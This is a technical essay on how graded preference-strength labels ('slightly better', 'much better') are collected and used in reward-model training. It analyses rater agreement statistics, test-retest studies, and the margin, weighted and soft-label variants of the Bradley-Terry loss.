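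Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's dollar amounts by that rater's standard deviation. Kaufmann and colleagues rank stated strengths only against others from the same rater. Both methods preserve the difference between one person's strong and weak preferences, so they suit trade-offs between prompts. They do not help when some users care more than others. If rescaling gave all of Gölz and colleagues' users the same spread of values, the majority's mild preferences would count as much as the minority's strong ones, and A would lose by 80 to 20. The ratings alone cannot show whether someone who often answers "much better" cares more or just uses the phrase more freely.

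Strength ratings are hard to compare across prompts, even with a single, perfectly consistent rater. NVIDIA's example about oxygen emission was rated "much better", the top category on its scale, so a pair in which one response gave dangerous medical advice could not be rated any higher. Whitfill and Slocum's argument requires a measure of how much each improvement matters, and a three-step scale of response quality may not provide one.

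## Do raters use the strength categories reliably?

Strength ratings can improve a reward model only if raters use "slightly better" and "much better" with some consistency. Researchers have checked this by comparing different raters' answers, asking the same people twice, and trying to predict one rater's choice from the others' ratings. Many of the resulting figures are high, but most of these measure agreement on which response is better rather than how much better, and the highest come from data that NVIDIA had already filtered for agreement.

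### Agreement between raters

NVIDIA measures agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. This statistic squares the difference between two raters' answers to the same pair, so that large disagreements count far more than small ones. It then compares the average with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference on the same pair) / (average squared difference between randomly matched answers)

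Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose two raters judge four pairs on NVIDIA's scale, where negative numbers favor Response 1.

| Pair | Rater A | Rater B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The squared differences average 1.5. Across all 16 combinations of one answer from rater A and one from rater B, they average 7.375, so kappa is 1 − 1.5/7.375 = 0.80. Two thirds of the disagreement comes from the third pair, where the raters chose opposite responses, though both thought the difference was slight. The rest comes from the two pairs on which they differ by one step of strength.

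For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 on the raw ratings. Keeping the three closest ratings and applying the two-point limit on their spread raised it to 0.843, and then dropping pairs whose average rounds to zero raised it to 0.878. They conclude that raters find it hard to agree on direction and strength together, but that the final data are reliable.

Filtering on agreement would have raised kappa whatever the raters did. If three raters ignored the responses and each threw a die to pick one of the six answers, their kappa would be 0. Of the 216 equally likely combinations of three throws, only 60 have a spread of two or less. In 54 of these, all three raters favor the same response, and the other 6 mix 1 and −1. Kappa among the 60 is 0.83, and it rises to 0.86 when the 6 mixed combinations are dropped because they round to zero. Random answers filtered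 this way therefore give nearly the same figures as the filtered answers from NVIDIA's trained raters.

NVIDIA's raters agreed much more than random ratings would. Their raw kappa was well above 0, and the spread rule removed 10% of their pairs, compared with 72% if the ratings were random. But the 10% somewhat understates their disagreement, because NVIDIA added raters when the first three disagreed, and the spread rule cannot reject a pair with five usable ratings. At least three of the five raters must favor the same response, and three ratings on the same side differ by at most two points.

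The dice example also shows how little kappa depends on strength. In the 54 surviving combinations, the raters agree perfectly on direction and not at all on strength, yet kappa is 0.86. (If the software counted −1 and 1 as neighboring steps, since the scale has no zero, kappa would be 0.77.) Raters could therefore reach 0.878 while agreeing only weakly on how much better one response is. The raw figure doesn't establish agreement on strength either, because two raters who picked the same response 79% of the time and chose the strength at random would also have a kappa of about 0.49.

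Wang and colleagues report these kappas for HelpSteer3-Preference after filtering: 0.890 overall, 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the multilingual part. They compare these with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, but that figure excludes pairs that round to zero, which the HelpSteer3 release keeps, so the fairer comparison is with 0.843.

The multilingual raters seem to have agreed about as closely as the general raters, despite their lower kappa. Kappa divides the disagreement by the overall spread of the answers, so raters who give firmer judgments get a higher kappa for the same amount of disagreement. The multilingual labels cluster near zero, with a standard deviation of 1.70 compared with 2.04 for general prompts. The kappas and standard deviations imply that the average squared difference between two raters was about 0.83 for multilingual prompts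 and 0.87 for general prompts. These estimates are approximate because the standard deviations describe the combined labels.

Agreement looks much worse in unfiltered data. *Diverging Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, where four people rated each pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where preferences were based on separate scores for each response. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favored different responses and at least one had a strong preference.

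However, a low kappa doesn't prove that raters were careless. Two raters with different tastes could each use the strength categories consistently and still have a low kappa between them. *Diverging Preferences* examined samples of disputed pairs and found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt had influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. It attributed 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases to errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently. These shares are rough, since the researchers who classified the disagreements had a kappa of only about 0.6 themselves.

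Raters can also agree on direction and differ on strength because one of them has misread something. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the page that accompanies the dataset, includes a pair of JavaScript programs that three raters scored −1, −3 and −2. All three preferred the first program, but one wrote that it still needed improvements and another that it was a complete solution. In separate written feedback on the same program, one reviewer called the code fully correct, while another wrongly said that it failed to reverse the order of the words. The pair passes the filter with a combined label of "better". Clearer definitions of the three categories would not have resolved this disagreement, because the reviewers differed over what the program did.

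### The same rater on another day

Asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. A language model wrote both answers, one with access to notes about the participant and one without. Participants chose from five options: either answer "much better", either answer "slightly better", or "about the same". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

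| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41 to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60 to 84% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57 to 77% |

The strong preferences were more stable by 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −6 to +36. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the 75 comparisons as independent when only ten people made them, and one erratic participant could shift the result. A study would need about 150 repeated comparisons in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

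The scoring also favors the strong category because it counts only the direction of a choice. Moving one step from "much better" to "slightly better" counts as the same choice, but moving one step from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a different one. "Much better" would therefore look more stable even if people wavered by one step equally often in both categories. For the same reason, the results don't show how many "much better" answers were still "much better" three days later, which would directly measure whether people repeat their strength ratings.

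Because of these figures, the researchers tested their model only on the 291 comparisons with clear preferences, out of 673 in which the participant had preferred one answer. Repeat ratings from ten people are weak evidence for excluding more than half of the stated preferences. The participants were also judging which answer they would personally like to receive, whereas NVIDIA's raters had detailed rules about errors and instructions and might give the same rating more often when they repeat a comparison.

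A weak preference should produce some instability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, and calls this a weak preference that can be reasonable to train on. If each choice were independent, two of that person's choices would match 62.5% of the time, close to the 58.6% in the table. So the "slightly better" answers may still carry information about which response people tend to prefer, even if they are unstable.

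The same paper also draws on decades of psychology experiments to argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. People can choose one option over another and then give the one they rejected a higher numerical rating. If the wording of the question or the layout of the page pushes most raters the same way, averaging more ratings won't remove the error.

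Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that people can lose track even of which response they preferred. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On four of each participant's trials, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many justified the rejected response in detail. This is limited evidence of unreliability, because the page showed only one response, and a participant could have had a sound preference between two unfamiliar texts but forgotten which was which. Wu also didn't ask how strong the preferences were.

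Other repeat tests gave mixed results. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), even qualified evaluators were often inconsistent when comparing complex, high-quality responses, and sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but two different people's ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other only 78% of the time.

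That suggests people can apply a graded scale consistently by their own standards, though judging similarity is simpler than judging preference. A tolerance of one point is generous. Answers chosen uniformly at random from a five-point scale would fall within it 52% of the time, and on NVIDIA's scale one point separates "slightly better" from "better".

### Predicting another rater's choice

If strength ratings carry information, a new rater should prefer a response more often when other raters called it much better than when they called it slightly better. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 in September 2026. For pairs with at least three ratings, they hid one rating at a time. When the remaining raters all favored the same response, the researchers averaged those raters' strength ratings and checked whether the rater whose rating was hidden had favored it too.

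The hidden rater agreed in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases in the weakest group, where the average strength was between 1 and 1.5. It agreed in all 1,864 cases in the middle group and all 2,065 in the strongest. The difference between the weakest and strongest groups was 3.65 percentage points (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32). A larger sample from the same dataset gave a similar difference of 4.20 points.

None of the 3,929 cases contains a disagreement, although raters normally disagree a good deal on this task. This is because NVIDIA had already limited the released ratings (at most three for each pair) to a spread of two points. The table lists every possible combination of two visible ratings that favor Response 2, and the mildest answer that would count as disagreement with each.

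| Visible ratings | Average strength | Mildest opposing answer | Spread | Could the pair be in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 3 | No |
| 2, 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | No |
| 1, 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 | No |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | −1 | 4 | No |
| 3, 3 | 3 | −1 | 4 | No |

Disagreement is possible only in the first row, so the middle and strongest groups had to show 100% agreement. A pair on which all three raters agree yields three test cases, one for each hidden rating. A pair split two to one yields only one, because hiding either majority rating leaves two raters who disagree. The 2,467 usable pairs gave 7,165 cases, so 2,349 pairs were unanimous and 118 were split. The published counts match this exactly, with 118 disagreements in the weakest group and none in the others.

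The raters in the earlier example, who chose their ratings by throwing dice, would also pass this test. After the same filter, their hidden ratings would agree with the visible ones 90% of the time in the weakest group and 100% of the time in the other two. The audit's statistical tests check whether strength and agreement are related in the released data, and the filter guarantees that they are.

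Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% figures don't imply universal agreement and that the audit doesn't show the categories to be equally spaced. But their main conclusion, that stronger ratings predict more reproducible choices, doesn't follow either, because the audit would have come out the same way if that conclusion were false. It may well be true, since people presumably agree more about large differences than small ones.

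The design is good, and it would be informative if applied to unfiltered ratings. MultiPref would be a natural choice because it has four ratings for each pair, and *Diverging Preferences* released the individual answers.

### Whether the steps mean the same thing

The best evidence that the categories are in the right order is their agreement with a separate set of ratings. Before comparing two responses, NVIDIA's raters scored each one for helpfulness on a five-point scale. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the combined preference label and the difference in the combined helpfulness scores. A one-point difference accompanied 58.0% of slight preferences, and a difference of three or four points accompanied 93.4% of strong preferences.

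The two measurements are not independent, because the same people gave both, one after the other, and may have chosen a preference to match the scores they had just entered. Averaging and filtering also removed much of the noise from each, so a single rater's scores and preferences would agree less closely. But the preferences do add information beyond the scores, since raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The close agreement between the two sets of ratings strongly suggests that "much better" usually marks a larger difference than "slightly better".

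Raters may also differ in what they mean by "much better", though the evidence on this is mostly indirect. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts scored paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared the same paintings in pairs. Their rankings agreed more when they compared the paintings (Kendall's W of 0.795) than when they scored them (0.697). Kendall's W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers matched the number of judgments, and the gap was largest for the more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

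Raters in those comparisons could only pick a winner or declare a tie. The results support the common view that a plain choice avoids differences in how people use a scale. Grading the preference brings some of those differences back, because each rater must decide where "slightly better" ends.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe preference strength as hard to measure reliably, partly because people have trouble judging their own judgments. They assume only that, within one rater's answers, a stronger rating tends to go with a larger gap, which is sensible given the evidence. A developer who assigns one fixed margin to each category makes the much stronger assumption that a category stands for the same gap for every rater.

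A fixed margin also requires a distance between the categories, which researchers have generally chosen by convention rather than by measuring what raters mean. Khorasani and colleagues use 1, 2 and 3 by default, which they describe as equally spaced operational margins. One of the models in *Diverging Preferences* counts a reward gap below 0.5 as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

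NVIDIA's helpfulness scores can't establish how far apart the strength categories are, because the spacing of the helpfulness scale is also unknown. Slight preferences go with a difference of about one point in helpfulness and strong ones with three or four. That would fit equal spacing fairly well if the helpfulness points were equally spaced, but the step from a 1 to a 2 may be much larger or smaller than the step from a 4 to a 5.

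Repeated choices could in principle give a better estimate of the gaps between responses, because the Bradley-Terry model converts probabilities into gaps. Ignoring moves to "about the same", we can assume that everyone in the memory study chose afresh each time, with the same probability of choosing the favored response for every pair in a category. For "slightly better", repeating 58.6% of choices then implies choosing the favored response about 71% of the time, a gap of 0.9. For "much better", repeating 73.9% implies choosing it about 85% of the time, a gap of 1.7. The gap for "much better" would therefore be about twice the gap for "slightly better", compared with three times on NVIDIA's scale.

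The sample is far too small to support that ratio. The 95% intervals for the gap run from 0 to 1.7 for "slightly better" and from 1.0 to 2.3 for "much better". A larger study would narrow the intervals, but it would still measure the gap relative to the noise in people's choices, which may vary between prompts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* estimates the boundaries from the strength labels, which avoids choosing the numbers by hand but requires other assumptions.

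A developer can therefore reasonably treat "much better" as marking a larger difference than "slightly better", on average and after combining several raters' labels. This evidence doesn't show how much larger the difference is, or whether the ratio between the two differences is the same across raters and kinds of prompt.

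## How does a margin change the Bradley-Terry loss?

Strength categories put preferences in order but don't fix the distances between them. Meta chose the distances by hand. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, subtracted a margin m from the reward gap inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m) = log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

The margin depends only on the category the rater picked. It was meant to make the reward model score responses further apart when they differ more. The researchers tried two sets of margins. The table lists both, with the loss for a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a score gap of 1.

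| Category | Small margin | Loss at Δ = 1 | Large margin | Loss at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.69 | 3 | 2.13 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.54 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

Both sets of margins are evenly spaced, and each large margin is three times the corresponding small one. Pairs in the bottom category keep the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

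With the large margin, a "significantly better" pair ranked correctly with a gap of 1 has a higher loss than a pair ranked the wrong way round by 1 has under the plain loss (1.31). A margin of m moves the whole loss curve m units to the right, so the gap has to reach 4 to bring the loss back down to 0.31.

### A soft push

The gradient shows what this does during training. Differentiating log(1 + e^(m − Δ)) with respect to Δ gives

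−e^(m − Δ) / (1 + e^(m − Δ)) = −σ(m − Δ)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is −σ(m − Δ), where m is the margin. It is negative, so widening the gap lowers the loss. At a gap of 1, its magnitude is 0.27 without a margin and 0.88 with a margin of 3.

The push weakens smoothly as the gap grows, from nearly 1 far below the margin to exactly 0.5 at the margin and nearly 0 far above it. A hard constraint would rule out any gap smaller than m, but with this loss a reward model can finish training with many gaps below their margins and have a higher loss as a result. Khorasani and colleagues make the same point when they call the margins in their version of DPO soft penalties. The push also continues past the margin, so a "slightly better" pair with a large margin of 1 and a gap of 6 still gets a faint push towards 7.

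For a single pair, the margin changes the size of the update to the model's parameters but not its direction. The update still raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The margin therefore acts like a weight on the pair that depends on the current gap between the two scores. The next table compares the size of the update with and without a margin of 3.

| Reward gap Δ | Push without margin | Push with m = 3 | Ratio |
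|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 1.05 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 10.5 |

The ratio approaches e³, or about 20, as the gap grows. When the model has a strong preference badly wrong, the margin makes almost no difference, because the plain loss already pushes close to its maximum. Most of the extra effort goes into pairs that the model already ranks correctly. That can still be useful if a wider gap on these pairs carries over to new ones, but it isn't an efficient way to correct mistakes. (The scaled loss multiplies the push by the same factor at every gap, so it does add force to the mistakes.)

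### The best-fitting gap when raters disagree

Disagreement among raters normally limits the reward gap, but a margin weakens this limit.

Suppose a share p of raters choose response A and the rest choose B, and everyone feels equally strongly, so the margin is m whichever side wins. Let Δ be A's score minus B's. The average loss is

−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m)

It is lowest where the two pushes balance:

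p σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) σ(m + Δ)

Writing x for e^Δ turns this into a quadratic equation:

(1 − p)x² − (2p − 1)e^m x − p = 0

Its positive root gives the best-fitting gap:

Δ = log( [(2p − 1)e^m + √((2p − 1)²e^(2m) + 4p(1 − p))] / [2(1 − p)] )

With m = 0 the square root equals 1, and the formula reduces to log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

| Share choosing A | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
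|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

With a margin, an even split between raters still gives a score gap of zero, and the response most raters prefer still gets the higher score. But the margin widens the gap for disputed pairs as well as for pairs where raters agree. If 60% of raters prefer A, a margin of 3 produces a gap of 2.32, which is wider than the gap a 90–10 split produces without a margin. Read as a Bradley-Terry probability, a gap of 2.32 would mean that 91% of raters prefer A.

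This happens because both groups push with nearly full force while the gap is well inside the range from −m to m. The larger group therefore moves the gap upwards until its push starts to fade near m. For large margins, the best gap is close to m + log[(2p − 1)/(1 − p)], so the size of the majority only adjusts the margin that the developer chose. A margin of m = 3 makes the disputed pair's gap almost six times as large, while the 90–10 pair's gap slightly more than doubles.

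Llama 2's raters could easily produce such data. Suppose many prompts each have one chatty answer and one terse answer, and raters who care about tone label whichever answer they prefer "significantly better". Each pair has only one label, but a reward model that treats the pairs as alike will learn a single gap for all of them, as if many raters had judged one pair. If 60% of the labels favor the chatty answer, the best-fitting gap is 2.32. The MultiPref data showed that strong disagreements of this kind do occur.

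The two sides can also differ in how strongly they prefer their choice. If 60% call A "slightly better" and 40% call B "significantly better", with large margins of 1 and 3, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 0.40 above B's, almost the same gap as under the plain loss. The minority's larger margin offsets the widening that margins would otherwise cause, but A still scores higher.

Margins could put the minority's choice ahead only if the minority were larger. When the reward gap is zero, each label's gradient with respect to the gap has size σ(m), which is 0.5 with no margin and never exceeds 1, so one label can count at most twice as much as another. With Llama 2's large margins, raters who answer "significantly better" outweigh a majority who answer "negligibly better" only if they make up more than 34% of raters. In the earlier example, where 20% of raters found A much better and 80%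 found the alternative slightly better, no choice of nonnegative margins would put A ahead. Margins are therefore a poor way to account for a small group's strong preferences.

### Why the loss is not a model of the categories

The plain loss follows from the assumption that a rater picks the preferred response with probability σ(Δ). *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that the margin loss doesn't follow from any model of how raters assign categories.

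Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) partly answer this in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, which uses margins in DPO and calls them offsets. They prove that σ(Δ − m) is also a probability. If raters perceive each response's value with the kind of random error that justifies the Bradley-Terry model, σ(Δ) is the probability that the perceived difference is above zero, and σ(Δ − m) is the probability that it is above m. Minimizing the margin loss therefore maximizes the probability that the preferred response seems better by more than m.

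But "better by more than m" doesn't correspond to a category. A perceived difference of 3.5 is above 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it would count towards every category at once. A model of the categories would need ranges that don't overlap. The table applies Llama 2's large margins in both ways to a pair with a true gap of 2.

| Category | Chance the perceived difference is above the margin | Chance it is between this margin and the next |
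|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better (0) | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| Slightly better (1) | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| Better (2) | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| Significantly better (3) | 0.269 | 0.269 |

The numbers in the last column add up to 0.881, and the remaining 0.119 is the chance that the rater prefers the other response. The numbers in the middle column, which the margin loss uses, add up to 2.38 even before counting answers that favor the other response, so they can't be the probabilities of the different answers a rater might give.

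The loss also fails as a probability model of the direction alone, with the category taken as given. At a gap of zero with a margin of 3, it assigns a probability of 0.047 to each response winning, which leaves 0.905 unaccounted for. Khorasani and colleagues mention a related model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, which extends Bradley-Terry by counting a perceived difference smaller than some threshold as a tie. In that model, the missing 0.905 would be the probability of a tie. Llama 2's raters had to choose a winner, though, so the data contain no ties to limit the gaps.

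The difference matters most for weak preferences. In a model with separate ranges, a "slightly better" label is most probable when the gap is 1.5, halfway between the margins of 1 and 2, so training on that label would shrink a gap of 6. Under the margin loss, a "slightly better" label also widens the gap, but less strongly than a "significantly better" label does. No label trains the reward model to give two responses similar scores, so similar scores can result only from conflicting labels or from updates too weak to separate the responses.

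A developer also can't fit the margins by minimizing this loss, because lowering m lowers the loss on any data. An optimizer that could adjust the margins would reduce them to zero, or below zero if negative values were allowed. The developer has to set them by hand or compare several sets of margins on held-out pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* adds that this tuning must be repeated whenever the scale gains a step or its wording changes.

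A loss with a margin may still work well. Many successful classifiers use losses that aren't likelihoods, and reward models are mainly used to rank responses. But a developer can no longer read σ(Δ) as the share of people who would agree with a preference, and no single correction restores that reading because margins differ between pairs.

### The units of a margin

The margin is subtracted from the difference between two rewards, so it has the same units as the scores, which are log-odds in the plain model. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 therefore correspond to multiplying the odds by about 2.7, 7.4 and 20. To reach the same loss as a "negligibly better" pair, a "significantly better" pair needs about 20 times the odds under Llama 2's large margins and 2.7 times under the small ones.

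However, where the choices are consistent, gaps keep growing during training, so a fixed margin becomes smaller relative to them. At a gap of 8, a margin of 3 raises the push from 0.0003 to 0.007, which is 20 times as large but still very small. The same margins can therefore dominate a short training run but hardly matter late in a long one. They may also affect two reward models differently if their scores spread out at different rates.

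A constant that multiplies the reward inside the sigmoid also changes the reward gap that a given margin corresponds to. In their work on routes across a grid, Papadimitriou and Brown multiply the reward by a constant β before they subtract the margin, so a margin of 3 corresponds to a reward gap of 3/β, or 1.5 if β is 2.

The same ambiguity arises when noise varies between prompts. Khorasani and colleagues divide by a noise scale q and compare two places to put the margin. In (Δ − m)/q, the margin is in units of reward, and the push falls to half its maximum at Δ = m on every prompt. In Δ/q − m, the margin is in units of noise, and the halfway point is at Δ = qm. With m = 3 and q = 2, the halfway points are at gaps of 3 and 6, respectively. The first version fits if raters use "much better" to describe the size of the difference, and the second fits if they use it to describe how clearly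 the difference stands out from their uncertainty.

### Large-margin classification

Margins were common in machine learning long before reward models. A classifier scores each possible label, and a large-margin method trains it to score the right label higher than the others by some minimum amount. The best-known loss of this kind is the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), whose gradient has constant size while the score gap Δ is below the margin m and is zero once Δ reaches it. The Llama 2 loss is a smoothed version of the hinge loss, and the two curves almost coincide when the margin and the gaps are large compared with 1.

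Amini and colleagues connect their offset to softmax-margin, which Gimpel and Smith published in 2010. Softmax-margin raises the score of each wrong answer during training, and raises it more for a more serious mistake, so the right answer has to beat that mistake by a wider gap. With only two answers, this is exactly the margin loss, provided that the margin is never negative. Papadimitriou and Brown reached the same formula from image classification, where researchers subtract a constant from the right label's score to separate the classes more widely.

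The usual justification for a margin is that it improves generalization. If the model's errors on new examples shift the gap by up to 1, a training gap of 3 leaves the ranking intact, while a gap of 0.5 might not. But this argument requires a limit on the size of the scores. Without one, a reward model that ranks every training pair correctly can satisfy any set of margins by multiplying all its scores by a large enough number, without learning anything new about the responses. Classical large-margin methods prevent this by penalizing large weights. In reward modeling, the limit usually comes from stopping after one pass through the data, which controls the size of the scores much less exactly.

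Lambert lists the margin loss under regularization, alongside methods that stop a model from changing too much. The margin requires more of the model than a correct ranking, but it pushes the scores apart, while most regularization restrains them.

### Margins that are differences between scores

In one special case it's possible to say exactly what a margin teaches. Suppose every response has a known number h, such as a quality rating, and the margin for each pair is the chosen response's h minus the rejected response's h. Then, with r for the reward model's score,

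Δ − m = [r(chosen) − h(chosen)] − [r(rejected) − h(rejected)]

The loss is now the plain Bradley-Terry loss for the score s = r − h. Training fits s to the raters' choices as if there were no margin, so the reward model's score, r = s + h, is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward plus h.

For example, suppose A's h is 3 points above B's and 60% of raters choose A. The best gap in s is 0.41, so the best gap in r is 3.41. If only 40% choose A, the best gap in r is −0.41 + 3 = 2.59, so A still gets the higher score although most raters preferred B. This differs from the earlier calculation because the margin is 3 when A wins and −3 when B wins. Llama 2's margins are never negative, so they can't overturn a majority of equally strong preferences in this way.

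*Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces* (2021) describes a close parallel in classification, a loss for data in which some labels are rare. The margin for one label over another is the logarithm of how many times rarer the first is, so a label with 1% of the examples has a margin of log 10, or 2.3, over a label with 10%. This margin is the difference between two fixed numbers, one per label, and it effectively adds a bonus to the scores of rare labels.

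Margins based on strength categories need not be differences of this kind, since the top of the scale can cap the margin between the best and worst of three responses. But most prompts have only one pair, and for a single pair, setting h to m for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one always works. Khorasani and colleagues checked the combined labels in NVIDIA's data, excluding one comparison in each dataset that paired a response with itself. Suitable values of h exist for every prompt in HelpSteer2 and for all but 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3.

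On such data, the margin loss is formally a plain Bradley-Terry loss plus an h for each training response, but nobody knows h for a new response. If h came from a formula or another model, a developer could train an ordinary reward model and add h afterwards, with the same result in principle. With human strength labels, the reward model has to learn from the text which responses should have a high h. Where it can't tell similar pairs apart, as with the chatty and terse answers, it can't reproduce their separate values of h, so it learns the stretched compromise calculated above.

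## Can strength be used as a weight or a soft label instead?

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compared Llama 2's margin with a loss of their own, which multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by a weight w:

loss = −w log σ(Δ)

The weight is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair then contributes as much to the total loss as three copies of it would under the plain loss. (The match isn't exact in practice, because three copies would usually fall in different batches and the model would change in between.)

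The ratios between the weights matter more than their size. NVIDIA trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so tripling every weight would change very little. In HelpSteer2-Preference, "slightly better" pairs are about 43% of the pairs with a winner. Under these weights, they make up 20% to 27% of the total weight, depending on how the other pairs divide between "better" and "much better".

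The push on the gap is w(1 − σ(Δ)), the plain push multiplied by w at every gap. This makes the loss curve steeper but doesn't shift it sideways, so the scaled loss sets no minimum gap. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the losses at several reward gaps. The table gives their losses for a "much better" pair and adds the push at each gap.

| Reward gap Δ | Scaled loss, w = 3 | Margin loss, m = 3 | Push, scaled | Push, margin |
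|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 3.94 | 4.02 | 2.19 | 0.98 |
| −3 | 9.15 | 6.00 | 2.86 | 1.00 |

They argue that a loss of 2.13 on a correctly ranked pair is a fault of the margin, because such a loss could lead the model to optimize away from a correct prediction. That seems doubtful, because the margin loss still pushes this pair's gap wider and could only spoil the ranking indirectly, through parameters the pair shares with others. The scaled loss pushes almost as hard at the same point (0.81 compared with 0.88), even though its value is less than half as large.

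Their argument is stronger for pairs the model ranks wrongly. At a gap of −3, the scaled loss is about 50% higher than the margin loss, but its gradient is nearly three times as large. The scaled loss has the larger gradient up to a gap of about 0.86, and the margin loss has the larger one above that.

Wang and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to be more robust to labeling errors, since raters should make more errors on slight preferences. Suppose 20% of "slightly better" labels and 5% of "much better" labels are wrong, with equal numbers of each. Then 12.5% of all labels are wrong, but they get only 8.75% of the weight. The scaled loss also gives less weight to "slightly better" labels that raters gave only because one of two equally good responses was shorter. But a wrong "much better" label does more damage than it would without scaling. If the model correctly disagrees with the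 label by 3 points, the scaled loss pushes the score difference towards the error with a gradient of 2.86, while the margin loss's gradient never exceeds 1.

### Steeper weights

Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, trained a reward model with the scaled loss on about 80,000 pairs, using strength labels from GPT-4o. They report better performance after changing the weights from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 10, but give no figures for that change alone.

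They attribute this to the weights' effect on how the reward gaps are distributed. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose gradient descent could move each pair's gap freely, starting from zero. By the time a pair with weight 1 reaches a gap of 3, a pair with weight 3 would reach 4.1 and a pair with weight 10 would reach 5.4. The lead of a pair with weight w over a pair with weight 1 approaches log w as training goes on, so weights of 1, 3 and 10 put the categories about 1.1 to 1.2 apart. Real pairs share parameters, so their gaps don't move this freely. But a weight can evidently widen the gaps of strong pairs in a short training run without setting a target for them.

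Steeper weights have a statistical cost. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The model card doesn't give the mix of labels, so the table uses two assumed mixes of 80,000 pairs.

| Slightly better / better / much better | Weights 1, 2, 3 | Weights 1, 3, 10 |
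|---|---|---|
| One third each | 68,600 | 47,500 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 66,100 | 39,900 |

In the second mix, the steeper weights halve the effective amount of data, and the fifth of pairs labeled "much better" gets 59% of the total weight. The formula assumes that every pair is equally noisy. If strong labels are more reliable, the reduction is smaller, but a ten-to-one weighting is hard to justify from the evidence on how raters use the categories. Steep weights also magnify differences between groups of raters, such as the firmer judgments in the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference.

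### Soft labels

Apple's developers treated a strength category as a probability. Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, used the same four categories as Llama 2 and gave each one a target p, the probability that the preferred response should win. The loss is

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

The plain loss is the special case p = 1. Differentiating with respect to Δ gives σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when σ(Δ) = p. Solving for the gap gives

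Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

| Category | Target p | Gap where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The gaps are unevenly spaced even though the targets are evenly spaced. The gap grows by 1.21 from "better" to "significantly better", two and a half times the increase between the two weakest categories.

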